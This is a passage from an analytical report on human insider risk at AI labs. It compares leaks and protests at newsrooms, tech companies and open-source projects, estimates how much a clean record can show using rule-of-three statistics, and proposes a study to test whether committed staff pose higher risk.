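It is harder to say how much a mission shared with the state restrains people. A patriotic analyst who gives secrets to another country betrays her own, and that must stop many people who are unhappy with a policy. A lab employee who gives a memo to a journalist betrays a company, and may think she is serving her country. But government staff also face stronger provocations. Manning saw a video of people being killed, and Diaz saw prisoners whom the Pentagon was keeping from their lawyers. Safety researchers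 are mostly alarmed by forecasts, which their colleagues can reasonably dispute. If a lab hid evidence that its model had killed people, its staff would face a choice much more like Manning's.

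## Comparison with newsrooms and activist technology firms

Journalists and technology workers are a closer comparison for AI lab staff than intelligence analysts are, because they can criticise their employers in public without committing a crime. Many journalists see their work as a public service, and since 2018 thousands of technology workers have campaigned against their companies' military contracts. Neither field has a counterpart to the espionage databases, so there is better evidence of what committed staff do than of how often they do it.

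### The unaired podcast at the New York Times

On 28 December 2023 the New York Times published an investigation in which reporters described sexual violence during the 7 October Hamas attack on Israel as systematic. The paper's podcast, The Daily, scheduled an episode about it for 9 January. A month after the article appeared, The Intercept's *New York Times Puts “Daily” Episode on Ice Amid Internal Firestorm* (2024) reported that producers had shelved the script because of doubts about the reporting. They had drafted a second script with major caveats that the article lacked, but hadn't aired it either.

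The Times's editors opened a leak inquiry and told staff that outsiders had obtained "confidential planning documents and draft scripts", according to NPR's *Newsroom at 'New York Times' fractures over story on Hamas attacks* (2024). Officers of the newsroom union said that no materials had leaked. Both accounts could be right if someone described the scripts to a reporter without handing them over. That would still be an unauthorised disclosure, but it would leave investigators much less evidence.

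Investigators questioned about 20 people, though Democracy Now! cited a Vanity Fair count of at least two dozen. The union filed a grievance accusing managers of singling out staff of Middle Eastern and North African descent. The union said investigators had asked for the membership list of a staff group and the names of colleagues who had privately raised concerns about an article. The Times denied targeting anyone for their ethnicity or associations.

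The inquiry ended in April without identifying the source. Joe Kahn, the executive editor, told staff it had reached no "definitive conclusion", according to The Intercept's *New York Times Brass Moves to Stanch Leaks Over Gaza Coverage* (2024). The same day, The Intercept published another leaked document, a style memo with instructions for reporters to restrict words such as "genocide" in coverage of the war, so the inquiry had apparently not deterred everyone from leaking.

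Nobody can establish the motive without identifying the source. The staff whom The Intercept quoted complained about professional standards, and one said the article "deserved more fact-checking and much more reporting". In March the Times reported that a video undercut the article's account from an Israeli paramedic who said he had found two teenage victims. The critics were therefore right to worry about that allegation, though the paper continued to stand behind the reporting.

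Someone might have leaked to correct a mistake, to change the Times's coverage of the war, or both. Leaking to The Intercept is consistent with any of these motives, because it had already published an analysis accusing the Times of favouring Israel. The Intercept is also the main source for the leakers' side of the story, and an outlet that receives a leak has an interest in presenting its sources as principled.

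### The BBC memo

Michael Prescott, a former political journalist, spent three years as an outside adviser to the BBC's editorial standards committee. In autumn 2025, after leaving the role, he sent the BBC's board a 19-page memo about what he considered unresolved failures of impartiality and accuracy. Its topics included the war in Gaza, transgender issues and Donald Trump, according to Reuters' *What are the key claims made in the leaked internal BBC memo?* The most damaging example was a *Panorama* documentary whose makers joined separate parts of Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, giving the impression that he had directly called for violence.

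In the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Prescott told MPs that he first sent the memo to the board. He said that when he thought the board wasn't taking it seriously enough, he sent it to the broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, and to the government department responsible for the BBC, hoping that someone senior would have a "quiet word". About six days later it was in the Daily Telegraph, which published its contents between 3 and 6 November, according to DW's *It's Trump vs. the press, again, with new threat to BBC* (2025).

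The BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned within days. The BBC apologised for the edit, and Trump sued for $10 billion, according to AFP's *BAFTA racial slur was breach of BBC editorial standards*. The document had these large consequences even though it contained no secret about a source or a security system.

Prescott told MPs he had given the memo to nobody else and did not know who leaked it. Robbie Gibb, a board member who had once run communications for a Conservative prime minister, denied knowing that it would leak. Ball's *If Michael Prescott didn’t leak the BBC bias dossier to the Telegraph* cites several unnamed sources who said Prescott was not the direct leaker. The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, opened a leak inquiry, but no result appears to have become public.

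The leaker may not have been a BBC insider. Officials at Ofcom and the department also had the memo, and one MP at the hearing mentioned a report that it was circulating among other government departments. A civil servant who leaked it would have breached the government's trust rather than the BBC's.

The leaker's motive is just as uncertain. CJR's *The Plan to Bring Down a Giant* (2025) attributes the crisis to a coordinated attack by right-wing forces. According to Cyprus Mail's *BBC is not institutionally biased, says author of explosive memo* (2025), Prescott and Gibb both denied mounting an ideological attack together, and Prescott called himself a "centrist dad". But their denials don't show what the leaker believed. The leaker may have wanted to weaken the BBC or to force it to improve.

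Prescott's own conduct was closer to whistleblowing than to leaking, because he complained to the people in charge and then to officials with some responsibility for the BBC. He also thought the leak had harmed his cause. He told MPs that people with other politics were less willing to take his concerns seriously because a conservative newspaper had broken the story.

Other employees could instead conclude from the same events that leaking can work when months of internal argument have failed. The standards committee had discussed a critical report on the documentary in January and again in May, and Shah admitted that it had wrongly let the matter rest because no member of the public had complained. Within a week of the Telegraph publishing the memo, the BBC had received about 500 complaints, reviewed the edit and apologised.

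### A profession that honours leaks

News organisations depend on people breaking other employers' rules. In an interview carried by Connecticut Public (2024), NPR's media correspondent pointed out that the Times relies on leaks from government and business for its investigations. Some of the paper's former journalists were surprised that it would look for a leaker at all. "It's not something we do," a Times employee said in The Daily Beast's *NY Times Hunts for Leaker After Report on Nixed Podcast Episode*.

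The Times still defends that principle when the government is looking for the source. In July 2026 the Justice Department demanded phone records and testimony from Times reporters who had written about security weaknesses in the new presidential aircraft. The department wanted to identify their confidential sources, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026). *DOJ drops subpoenas against 3 New York Times reporters* (Straight Arrow News) reported that the department withdrew the subpoenas while a judge was considering the Times' request to reject them.

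A newspaper can consistently protect its sources from prosecutors and forbid its own staff to share drafts. Kahn argued that colleagues need confidentiality to discuss unpublished work candidly, and a reporter who revealed a source's name would break one of the profession's strictest rules. Journalists therefore learn two norms, one favouring disclosure in the public interest and one favouring confidentiality. An unhappy employee must decide which applies to a dispute inside the newsroom.

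The norm in favour of disclosure could still make a leak more likely. A journalist who has spent years persuading officials to share documents may feel less guilty about sharing one herself. She also knows reporters elsewhere and knows how to avoid leaving a trail, and her colleagues may be reluctant to name her to an investigator.

The Los Angeles Times suspended its business editor, Kimi Yoshino, in 2018 while investigating who had leaked a recording of its editor-in-chief. WUNC's *'LA Times' Business Editor Returns After Internal Leak Inquiry* (2018) reports that the newsroom applauded when she returned. The applause doesn't show that she was the source or that her colleagues approved of the leak, since they may just have disliked how managers had treated her. But a suspected leaker at a bank would be unlikely to get the same welcome. Shah told MPs that, in a journalistic organisation,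 "it does not surprise me that we leak". A fellow board member suggested that the leaks might be a sign of how good the BBC's journalists were.

In both the Times and BBC cases, the leaked material concerned how managers had handled disputed journalism, which made it useful in an argument about standards. The nearest equivalent at an AI lab is a memo about a skipped safety test, not a set of model weights. Lab staff also have a professional norm of openness, because many came from universities, where researchers gain status by publishing. That norm might make them more willing to discuss a new method with a friend at another company.

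### Protests against military contracts

Technology workers offer a closer comparison, since they have similar skills, sign similar confidentiality agreements and sometimes work for the same companies. Three campaigns against military or security contracts show how far large numbers of unhappy employees were prepared to go:

| Campaign | Signatures | Resignations in protest | Dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
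| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | More than 4,000 | About 12 | None known |
| Google, Project Nimbus, 2024 | More than 90 Google staff, on an anonymous letter in 2021 | At least 2 | About 50, by the organisers' count |
| Microsoft, Israeli military contracts, 2025 | More than 1,500, by the organisers' count | At least 2 | At least 7 |

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google had joined it quietly, and many employees learned of the company's role in early 2018. Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. Nearly 5% of the company's staff of about 85,000 signed the letter. That share is similar to the lower estimates of the share of frontier lab staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, although the Maven signatories were openly opposing their employer.

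The protest worked. In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. In February 2025 it removed that commitment. Employees who had stayed because of the 2018 promise had good reason to think the company had broken its ideological contract with them.

By 2024 Google had become much less tolerant. On 16 April 2024 employees occupied parts of its offices in New York and California, including the office of the head of its cloud business, to protest Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and more over the following week. It said all of them had taken part in disruptive activity, but the organisers said some had only watched.

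Microsoft's critics interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary celebration in April 2025 and its developer conference in May, and the company dismissed people after both events. One of those dismissed had already announced her resignation, so she appears in both columns of the table. In August, protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Police arrested seven people, only two of whom were current employees. Microsoft dismissed both, along with two other employees who had taken part in protests at its headquarters.

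Nearly all of this was open protest and involved no breach. An office sit-in breaks company rules and sometimes the law, but the participants want everyone to know who they are. Counting the 50 Google dismissals as insider cases would give a rate of nearly three per 10,000 employees for that year, almost entirely because of how Google responded to a sit-in.

### Leaks and interference during the protests

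Reporters obtained confidential material during all three campaigns. In 2018 the press obtained internal Google emails about Project Maven, including one in which a senior scientist urged colleagues not to mention AI when announcing the contract. In 2024 Time magazine reported on a draft contract between Google and Israel's defence ministry. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications used leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at the company and in Israeli intelligence to report that an Israeli unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

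Nobody has publicly identified the sources of these disclosures, and some may not have worked for the companies. If they did, their most plausible motive is opposition to the contracts, because the documents supported the campaigners' case and had little value to a competitor. There also seem to have been few sources. More than 4,000 people signed the Maven letter, but a handful of people, perhaps only one, could have supplied the emails.

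The Microsoft leak had more visible effect than the protests. In May 2025 the company said that a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report it opened another review, and in September it cut off some of the unit's services. Smith credited the newspaper's reporting. As at the BBC, an employee deciding between a petition and a leak could see that the leak had changed the company's position. The protests may, though, have made managers take the report more seriously.

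Interference with systems is much harder to find. In 2018 nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed to win sensitive military contracts. Their refusal delayed the work, but they told their managers, and declining to build something is different from damaging it. The closest case to covert action was the sit-in at Microsoft, whose participants Smith accused of hiding mobile phones in his office as crude listening devices. If they did, they were attempting unauthorised disclosure, which resembles the charge against the OpenAI engineer in 2026, although the protesters were in Smith's office openly.

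None of the companies has publicly accused a protester of deleting a customer's data, shutting down a service or altering a model, though they might have kept an incident quiet to avoid alarming customers. Thousands of people believed that their employer was helping to kill civilians, and many of the signatories were engineers, some of whom presumably had enough access to attempt sabotage. The absence of any known case is some of the best evidence that strong conviction and technical access are not enough to cause sabotage.

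### Two Twitter employees and a contractor

On 2 November 2017, Donald Trump's Twitter account disappeared for 11 minutes. Twitter said a customer support worker had deactivated it on their last day of work. People who disliked Trump celebrated the unknown worker as a hero, and it was easy to assume a political motive.

The worker later came forward as Bahtiyar Duysak, a contractor from Germany. He told the news site TechCrunch that someone had reported Trump's account near the end of his final shift, and that he had started to deactivate it but never expected the deactivation to go through. He called it a mistake. His account is self-serving, since admitting a deliberate act could have exposed him to legal trouble, but no public evidence contradicts it. He faced no known charges. Twitter restored Trump's account and added safeguards.

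The more serious case attracted less attention at first. In November 2019 American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with acting as unregistered agents of Saudi Arabia. Ahmad Abouammo had managed media partnerships in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer. Prosecutors said the two men had looked up private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government, in 2014 and 2015. Alzabarah allegedly accessed data from more than 6,000 accounts. Such data can include email addresses and phone numbers, which a government could use to find and imprison an anonymous critic.

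Prosecutors alleged that Abouammo received a luxury watch from a Saudi official and at least $200,000. In August 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as a foreign agent, money laundering, falsifying a record and conspiracy to commit fraud, but acquitted him on several other counts. A judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024 but ordered a new sentencing. The Supreme Court later agreed to consider whether prosecutors had tried the false-record charge in the right place, which does not affect the evidence about payment.

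Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia in December 2015, soon after Twitter confronted him, and has never stood trial. He was a Saudi citizen, so loyalty to his country may have influenced him. Neither man's case depends on the political beliefs that Twitter's staff were known for.

Twitter had a reputation as a politically liberal company, and many of its employees disliked Trump. But the one act that seemed to express that dislike lasted 11 minutes and may have been an accident. The employees accused of endangering users had allegedly worked for a foreign government, at least one of them for money. A security team that concentrated on its staff's opinions of Trump would have focused on the wrong risk.

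### Sabotage by open-source maintainers

Politically motivated sabotage happens in software, but the clearest examples come from outside the large companies. Much of the world's software relies on open-source packages, which are free code that programmers reuse. A single volunteer often maintains a package and can publish a new version without anyone's approval. Other people's computers may then install it automatically.

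In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, the maintainer of a software package called node-ipc added code that overwrote files with heart symbols on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. Programmers were downloading the package about a million times a week, mostly because other popular software depended on it. After other developers discovered the code, the maintainer replaced it with a version that left an anti-war message on the user's desktop.

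Programmers call such changes "protestware". MIT Technology Review reported that month that observers had found about two dozen open-source projects with code protesting against the war. Most only displayed messages, but at least one was destructive. If node-ipc was the only destructive one, it made up about 4% of the projects. Even among people who were willing to protest through their software and didn't need permission, very few chose to cause damage.

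The count covers only a few weeks and the projects that someone noticed. It also can't give a breach rate, because nobody knows how many maintainers cared as much about the war but left their code alone. That number must be large, since the main JavaScript registry by itself held about two million packages at the time, although many were abandoned or trivial.

Other well-known cases mix politics with personal grievance. In January 2022 the maintainer of two popular packages, colors and faker, deliberately broke them. One began printing the word "liberty" and then nonsense in an endless loop. He had complained that rich companies used his work without paying him, so money and resentment are at least as plausible motives as ideology.

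A maintainer can also disrupt a company by withdrawing code. Seth Vargo, a former employee of the software company Chef, did this in September 2019 after learning that Chef had a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Removing his packages disrupted some of Chef's customers. He publicly explained what he had done and why, and within days Chef said it would not renew the contract.

Unlike lab employees, these maintainers usually owned or controlled the code, had no employer to answer to, and had signed no agreement with the companies that relied on them. Vargo was arguably entitled to remove his own work. The node-ipc case is closer to a breach, because users had trusted the maintainer with access to their machines and he used that access to destroy their files.

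### Conditions the labs share

The technology protests are the best guide to what unhappy lab staff will probably do, because the people and workplaces are so similar. Most will sign something or stay silent, a few will resign, and a very small number may give documents to a journalist. Events at the labs have followed a similar pattern. Lab staff are also hard to replace, which was the advantage that ended the Maven contract.

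The absence of sabotage at Google is only partly reassuring about the AI labs. Google's protesters opposed what one customer might do with a product, and if they lost, they could continue the campaign the following year. A safety pessimist who thinks the next model could end civilisation may not expect another chance to prevent it.

Like newsroom staff, employees of AI labs have sympathetic outsiders to turn to. Journalists cover the labs closely, and safety organisations and former colleagues can understand technical documents without much explanation. This makes disclosure easy, especially of material that embarrasses management. But unlike journalists, most AI researchers don't belong to a profession that depends on leaks, and many safety pessimists think secrecy about methods is a virtue.

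Sabotage was possible in the open-source cases because one person could change widely used software without a second person checking. Some labs have had the same weakness, which was enough to allow xAI's unauthorised prompt changes in 2025 and the alleged disruption of a training run at ByteDance. Requiring a colleague to approve each change would have made all of these acts harder, whatever the person's motive, but it would not stop someone from describing a memo to a reporter over the phone.

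## What so few cases can show

Nobody has confirmed a case of an AI lab employee stealing weights or sabotaging a model out of conviction, and the protests at Google and Microsoft led to no known sabotage either. This is only somewhat reassuring, because serious insider cases are so rare, and the labs still so small, that the record could easily look the same even if strong beliefs doubled the risk.

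### What a clean record rules out

Surgeons face the same problem when an operation has gone well every time so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule of three for such cases. If a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, its true probability could still be as high as 3/*n*. A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of 3%.

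The 3 comes from finding the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases. If each employee has a yearly probability *r* of becoming an insider, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* person-years is about e^(−*rn*), which equals 5% when *rn* is about 3.

The largest labs now employ roughly 25,000 people, but they had far fewer for most of the past three years. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figures from the company's registration filing. OpenAI had 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Mint's *AI boom?* An average of 15,000 staff across the labs over three years is a plausible round number for illustration.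 It gives 45,000 person-years, so the highest rate compatible with no cases is about

3 ÷ 45,000 = 1 in 15,000 people a year.

Three years without an ideological theft or sabotage would therefore be compatible with no risk at all or with an average of one case a year. That upper limit is about 500 times the estimated rate of ideological cases among American clearance holders. A clean record would be evidence against a rate as high as the one at wartime Los Alamos, which would have produced about 18 cases. But if companies discovered and disclosed only one insider in ten, the expected number of known cases would fall to 1.8, with about a one-in-six chance of seeing none.

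The rule gives a pessimistic limit, so it is poorly suited to comparing groups. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using it in comparisons can produce incoherent results. Suppose that 1,500 of the 15,000 staff are strongly committed to a cause and that nobody in either group has become an insider. The upper limit is 1 in 1,500 a year for the committed staff and 1 in 13,500 for everyone else. The limit for the committed staff is nine times higher only because their group is smaller.

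### Detecting a doubled risk

Some cases will probably turn up, but a handful may not be enough to test part C. Suppose, again for illustration, that ordinary workplaces with similarly valuable secrets have one serious insider case per 20,000 staff a year. At that rate, the labs should have 2.25 cases in 45,000 person-years, or 4.5 if a belief-heavy culture doubles the rate.

Researchers usually treat a result as evidence of a difference only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. At the ordinary rate, chance would produce five or more cases 7.8% of the time and six or more 2.7% of the time, so only six or more cases would meet that standard. Even if the culture had doubled the risk, the labs would have six or more cases only about 30% of the time. In the other 70%, researchers would find no clear difference and might wrongly conclude that the culture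 was harmless.

More data would help, but slowly:

| Person-years | Expected cases at the ordinary rate | Expected cases if the rate doubles | Cases needed to pass the test | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 6 | 30% |
| 90,000 | 4.5 | 9 | 9 | 54% |
| 180,000 | 9 | 18 | 15 | 79% |

With 15,000 staff, collecting 180,000 person-years would take 12 years, and by then the labs might have very different staff and security. Detecting a larger effect would take less data. If the culture quadrupled the risk, 45,000 person-years would be enough to detect the effect 88% of the time.

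These calculations also assume that researchers know the ordinary rate, which they don't. If they used the much lower rate among clearance holders, a single theft like Linwei Ding's would be enough to pass the test.

### High relative risk, low absolute risk

Part B compares committed staff with their colleagues. Imagine that three of the 15,000 staff become insiders over some period, and that two of the three come from the 1,500 who are strongly committed. The relative risk is

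(2 ÷ 1,500) ÷ (1 ÷ 13,500) = 18.

All but two of the 1,500 committed staff did nothing wrong, even though committed staff were 18 times as likely to become insiders. A company that refused to employ any of them would have prevented two cases but turned away 1,498 innocent people, including many who might have reported a colleague's suspicious behaviour.

The relative risk of 18 is also fragile. It would fall to 4.5 if investigators decided that one of the two committed insiders belonged with the other staff, and to 8 if the committed group turned out to have 3,000 members. Three cases can still be some evidence for part B. If commitment made no difference, the chance that at least two of the three insiders came from the committed tenth of the workforce would be just 2.8%. But that calculation is valid only if committed insiders are no more likely than others to come to public attention.

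### How cases become public

That assumption is doubtful, because journalists are very interested in safety researchers who fall out with their employers. A salesperson dismissed for copying a customer list would attract much less attention. Suppose the public is five times as likely to hear about a strongly committed insider as about any other insider. Even if commitment had no effect on behaviour, the chance that at least two of three known insiders were committed would rise from 2.8% to 29%.

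Companies can bias the count in the other direction by quietly firing people who leak embarrassing memos rather than drawing more attention to the memos with a trial. Public records could then overstate the share of insiders who acted for money, while news coverage overstates the share who acted on principle. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

Known cases also leave out the insiders nobody detected. CREST's *Ten Top Tips on Insider Risk*, which summarises a textbook by Paul Martin, calls the number of known cases "a bad metric" because it really measures how good an organisation is at finding insiders. If a lab starts catching 40% of insiders instead of 20%, its known cases will double even if its staff behave as before. OpenAI moved many engineers onto security work in August 2026, so a rise in known cases after that could be a sign of better detection.

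The definition of an insider can change the count even more. According to CREST, the British government's protective security agency used to apply the word to people who exploited their access or intended to, but since 2023 has applied it to everyone who has or had authorised access. By the newer definition, Anthropic had at least 5,300 insiders in September 2026, though nearly all of them had presumably done nothing wrong. The labs also write their own confidentiality rules, investigate suspected violations and choose what to publish. In the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, outsiders can't tell which rules the company thinks the researchers broke.

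Motives are harder still to establish. Someone accused of leaking has good reason to claim to have acted on principle, while their employer may prefer to call them careless or disloyal. In a debate recorded by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, Martin doubted that anyone could "ever get inside the head of an individual insider". He also objected to calling insiders "malicious", because the label depends on whose side one is on. His example was Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who secretly worked for Britain and was considered a hero there and a traitor in the Soviet Union.

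Investigators can test part B without being certain about motives, although Martin's doubt, taken literally, would make any test impossible. They can check whether people who held a belief before any breach later committed more breaches than similar colleagues who didn't hold it. That would show whether believers pose a higher risk, even if nobody could say exactly why any one of them acted.

### Other causes of a high rate

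Even an accurate count could mislead if committed staff differ from their colleagues in other ways. The most important difference is probably access. Suppose that 60% of committed staff have broad access to secrets, compared with 20% of everyone else, and that broad access makes a person ten times as likely to become an insider. If belief makes no difference at all, the relative risk for committed staff is still

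(0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.3.

An investigator who ignored access would conclude that belief had more than doubled the risk.

Fast hiring complicates comparisons between workplaces. At least 82% of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI plans to double its workforce as it pivots to enterprise AI* that the company's plans involved an average of about a dozen new hires a day. A company growing at that pace may check applicants less carefully, and managers may not know their staff well enough to notice when something is wrong. Both would raise the risk regardless of what the new employees believed.

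But the past three years may also understate the risk over a whole career. Most known insiders turn against their employer only after joining, and many of the labs' current staff have had little time to become disillusioned.

Foreign recruitment could raise the labs' rate of insider cases because their secrets are valuable. In its stock market filing, Anthropic warned that people might seek jobs there under false identities and that outsiders might pressure employees to share sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies routinely list possible risks in such filings, so the warning isn't evidence that either has happened. But both could involve people with no strong views about AI.

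Weak controls make breaches easier for everyone, but an organisation's culture may be part of why its controls are weak. An audience member at the CREST debate asked whether relying too much on a shared purpose could make an organisation overlook other risks. Martin said he knew of no evidence on this, but he guessed that a complacent sense of doing good "could be asking for trouble". He had sat on the board of the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, and had the impression that a tiny minority of charities had gone wrong partly because they trusted in their good intentions and neglected competent management.

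If that happens at AI labs, a belief-heavy culture could increase insider risk without producing any ideological insiders. Managers who think everyone shares the mission might give too many people access to the code, and one of them could steal it for money. The culture would then be partly to blame for the theft, even though the claim about ideological insiders would be false. A study that treated weak controls only as a rival explanation would miss this effect.

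### Rare events can still be serious risks

Risk can be high even when cases are few. Martin and Mercer define security risk as the harm likely to result if nobody takes further action, which depends on how bad an event would be as well as how often it happens. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on research from the PERSEREC centre, observes that spies and terrorists are typically the most damaging insiders and by far the rarest. Careless or poorly trained staff cause the most incidents.

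Suppose that a lab expects 20 leaked memos a year, each costing it $1 million, and puts the chance of losing the weights of its most dangerous model at 1 in 200 a year. If the theft would do $20 billion of harm, the expected yearly losses are

memos: 20 × $1 million = $20 million

weights: 1/200 × $20 billion = $100 million.

These invented figures show how an event that will probably not happen in the next century could deserve more attention than one that happens every few weeks. A single stolen copy of a model's weights could do enough harm to justify that attention, because nobody can recall weights once they have spread.

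This is a good reason to protect weights, but it isn't evidence for part B or part C. A copy taken for money could be just as dangerous as one taken on principle, although an open-source advocate might publish it while a thief would sell it to one buyer. Controls that stop any single employee from copying the weights would work against both, without the lab needing to find out what anyone believed.

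Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm can also justify almost anything. An employee can use such a calculation to excuse a leak, and a security manager can use one to excuse reading everyone's private messages. A manager who leaves out the harm that surveillance does, for example by making staff afraid to report safety problems, makes the same mistake as a leaker who counts only the lives a disclosure might save.

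### What security researchers know

Research on personnel security, the work of keeping trusted people trustworthy, offers little help with the missing numbers. In *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Martin wrote that some of the field's customs have "a remarkably thin evidence base" and that some published lists of warning signs seem to be little more than guesswork. At the CREST debate, he described a Coventry University project testing the hypothesis that nobody knows how to measure insider risk, or whether personnel security works. He said the hypothesis was "holding up quite well" after a year and a half.

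Several of the bluntest criticisms come from Martin, so they are not independent. But he has little obvious reason to belittle a field where he spent much of his career, and other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *SoK*, a literature review by Saddiqa and Ruohonen, found that psychological perspectives on insider threats remain underdeveloped.

Research on workplace culture is especially limited. According to *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, most studies focus on individuals' histories and personalities, while influences such as management and office climate are under-researched and poorly measured. The claim about AI labs is partly about the effect of culture, so it falls in this little-studied area.

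At the CREST debate, the psychologist Rosalind Searle described Italian and British studies in which formal codes of conduct were associated with more "moral disengagement", meaning that people found ways to see harmful behaviour as acceptable. Her explanation was that a written code can let an organisation feel it has dealt with the problem. The codes may not have caused the disengagement, because organisations with existing problems may be more likely to write them. The association is still a reason to doubt that a lab with a long list of principles must have trustworthy staff.

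### A study that could test the claim

A useful study would start by recording beliefs before anyone committed a breach. Once a year, independent researchers could confidentially ask staff at several labs about the risk of catastrophe, the pace of development, open weights and whether their employer was keeping its promises. They would also record each person's job, access and time at the company. They could then distinguish people who hold a belief from people who also think their employer has betrayed it.

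The survey shouldn't ask staff whether they would leak and count the answers as breaches. *Seven Science-Based Commandments* describes a university experiment in which only 20% of people who had said they would report sexual harassment did so, although reporting took little more than a click. Predictions about leaking could be just as unreliable, and people planning a theft would have a strong reason to lie.

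To measure behaviour, the labs would need to agree beforehand on which cases count, and report every confirmed breach to a shared, confidential register, including those that ended in a quiet dismissal. Reviewers from outside the companies could decide whether each case met the definition without seeing the person's survey answers. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information and incidents as the second-highest priority in AI security, so sharing these reports has support for other reasons too.

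For each insider, the researchers would select several colleagues with similar jobs, access and length of service, and compare the beliefs the two groups had recorded earlier. If 10% of the colleagues were strongly committed and commitment doubled the risk, about 18% of the insiders would be strongly committed. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 100 insiders. At the illustrative rate of one case per 20,000 staff a year, a workforce of 15,000 would take more than a century to produce that many.

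The study would therefore have to include lesser breaches, such as sending a restricted document to a friend. These happen often enough to be counted, but they may have different causes from the theft of weights. A finding that safety pessimists share more documents would support part B for disclosures, but it would not show that they are more likely to steal or sabotage anything.

Testing part C would require newsrooms, defence contractors and other mission-driven workplaces to use the same definitions. It would also require an estimate of how many breaches each workplace misses. With permission, testers could stage harmless thefts of marked files and see how many the security team noticed. If a lab caught 40% of the staged thefts and knew of four real cases, a rough estimate of the true number would be ten. The estimate would be less reliable for leaks by telephone or from memory, because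 staged thefts would reveal little about them.

Martin and Mercer call for experiments as well as observation. A lab couldn't ethically betray its employees' trust to see who leaked, but it could test a remedy. It might promise half its teams, chosen at random, that someone outside their chain of management would answer any safety objection in writing within two weeks. If those teams later had fewer unauthorised disclosures than the rest, that would be good evidence that ignoring objections leads to leaks, because random selection would tend to even out differences in access and hiring. If the difference was largest among committed staff, it would also suggest that how a lab treats believers affects the risk they pose.

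The greatest practical difficulty would be winning employees' trust. A file showing which of them think their company is endangering humanity would be valuable to a hostile manager, a journalist or a foreign intelligence service. Staff who feared a leak would give safe answers or none, and those with the strongest objections would probably be the first to refuse. The researchers would have to keep the answers outside the companies and publish only totals large enough to hide individuals, which would be difficult at a small lab with only one or two insiders.
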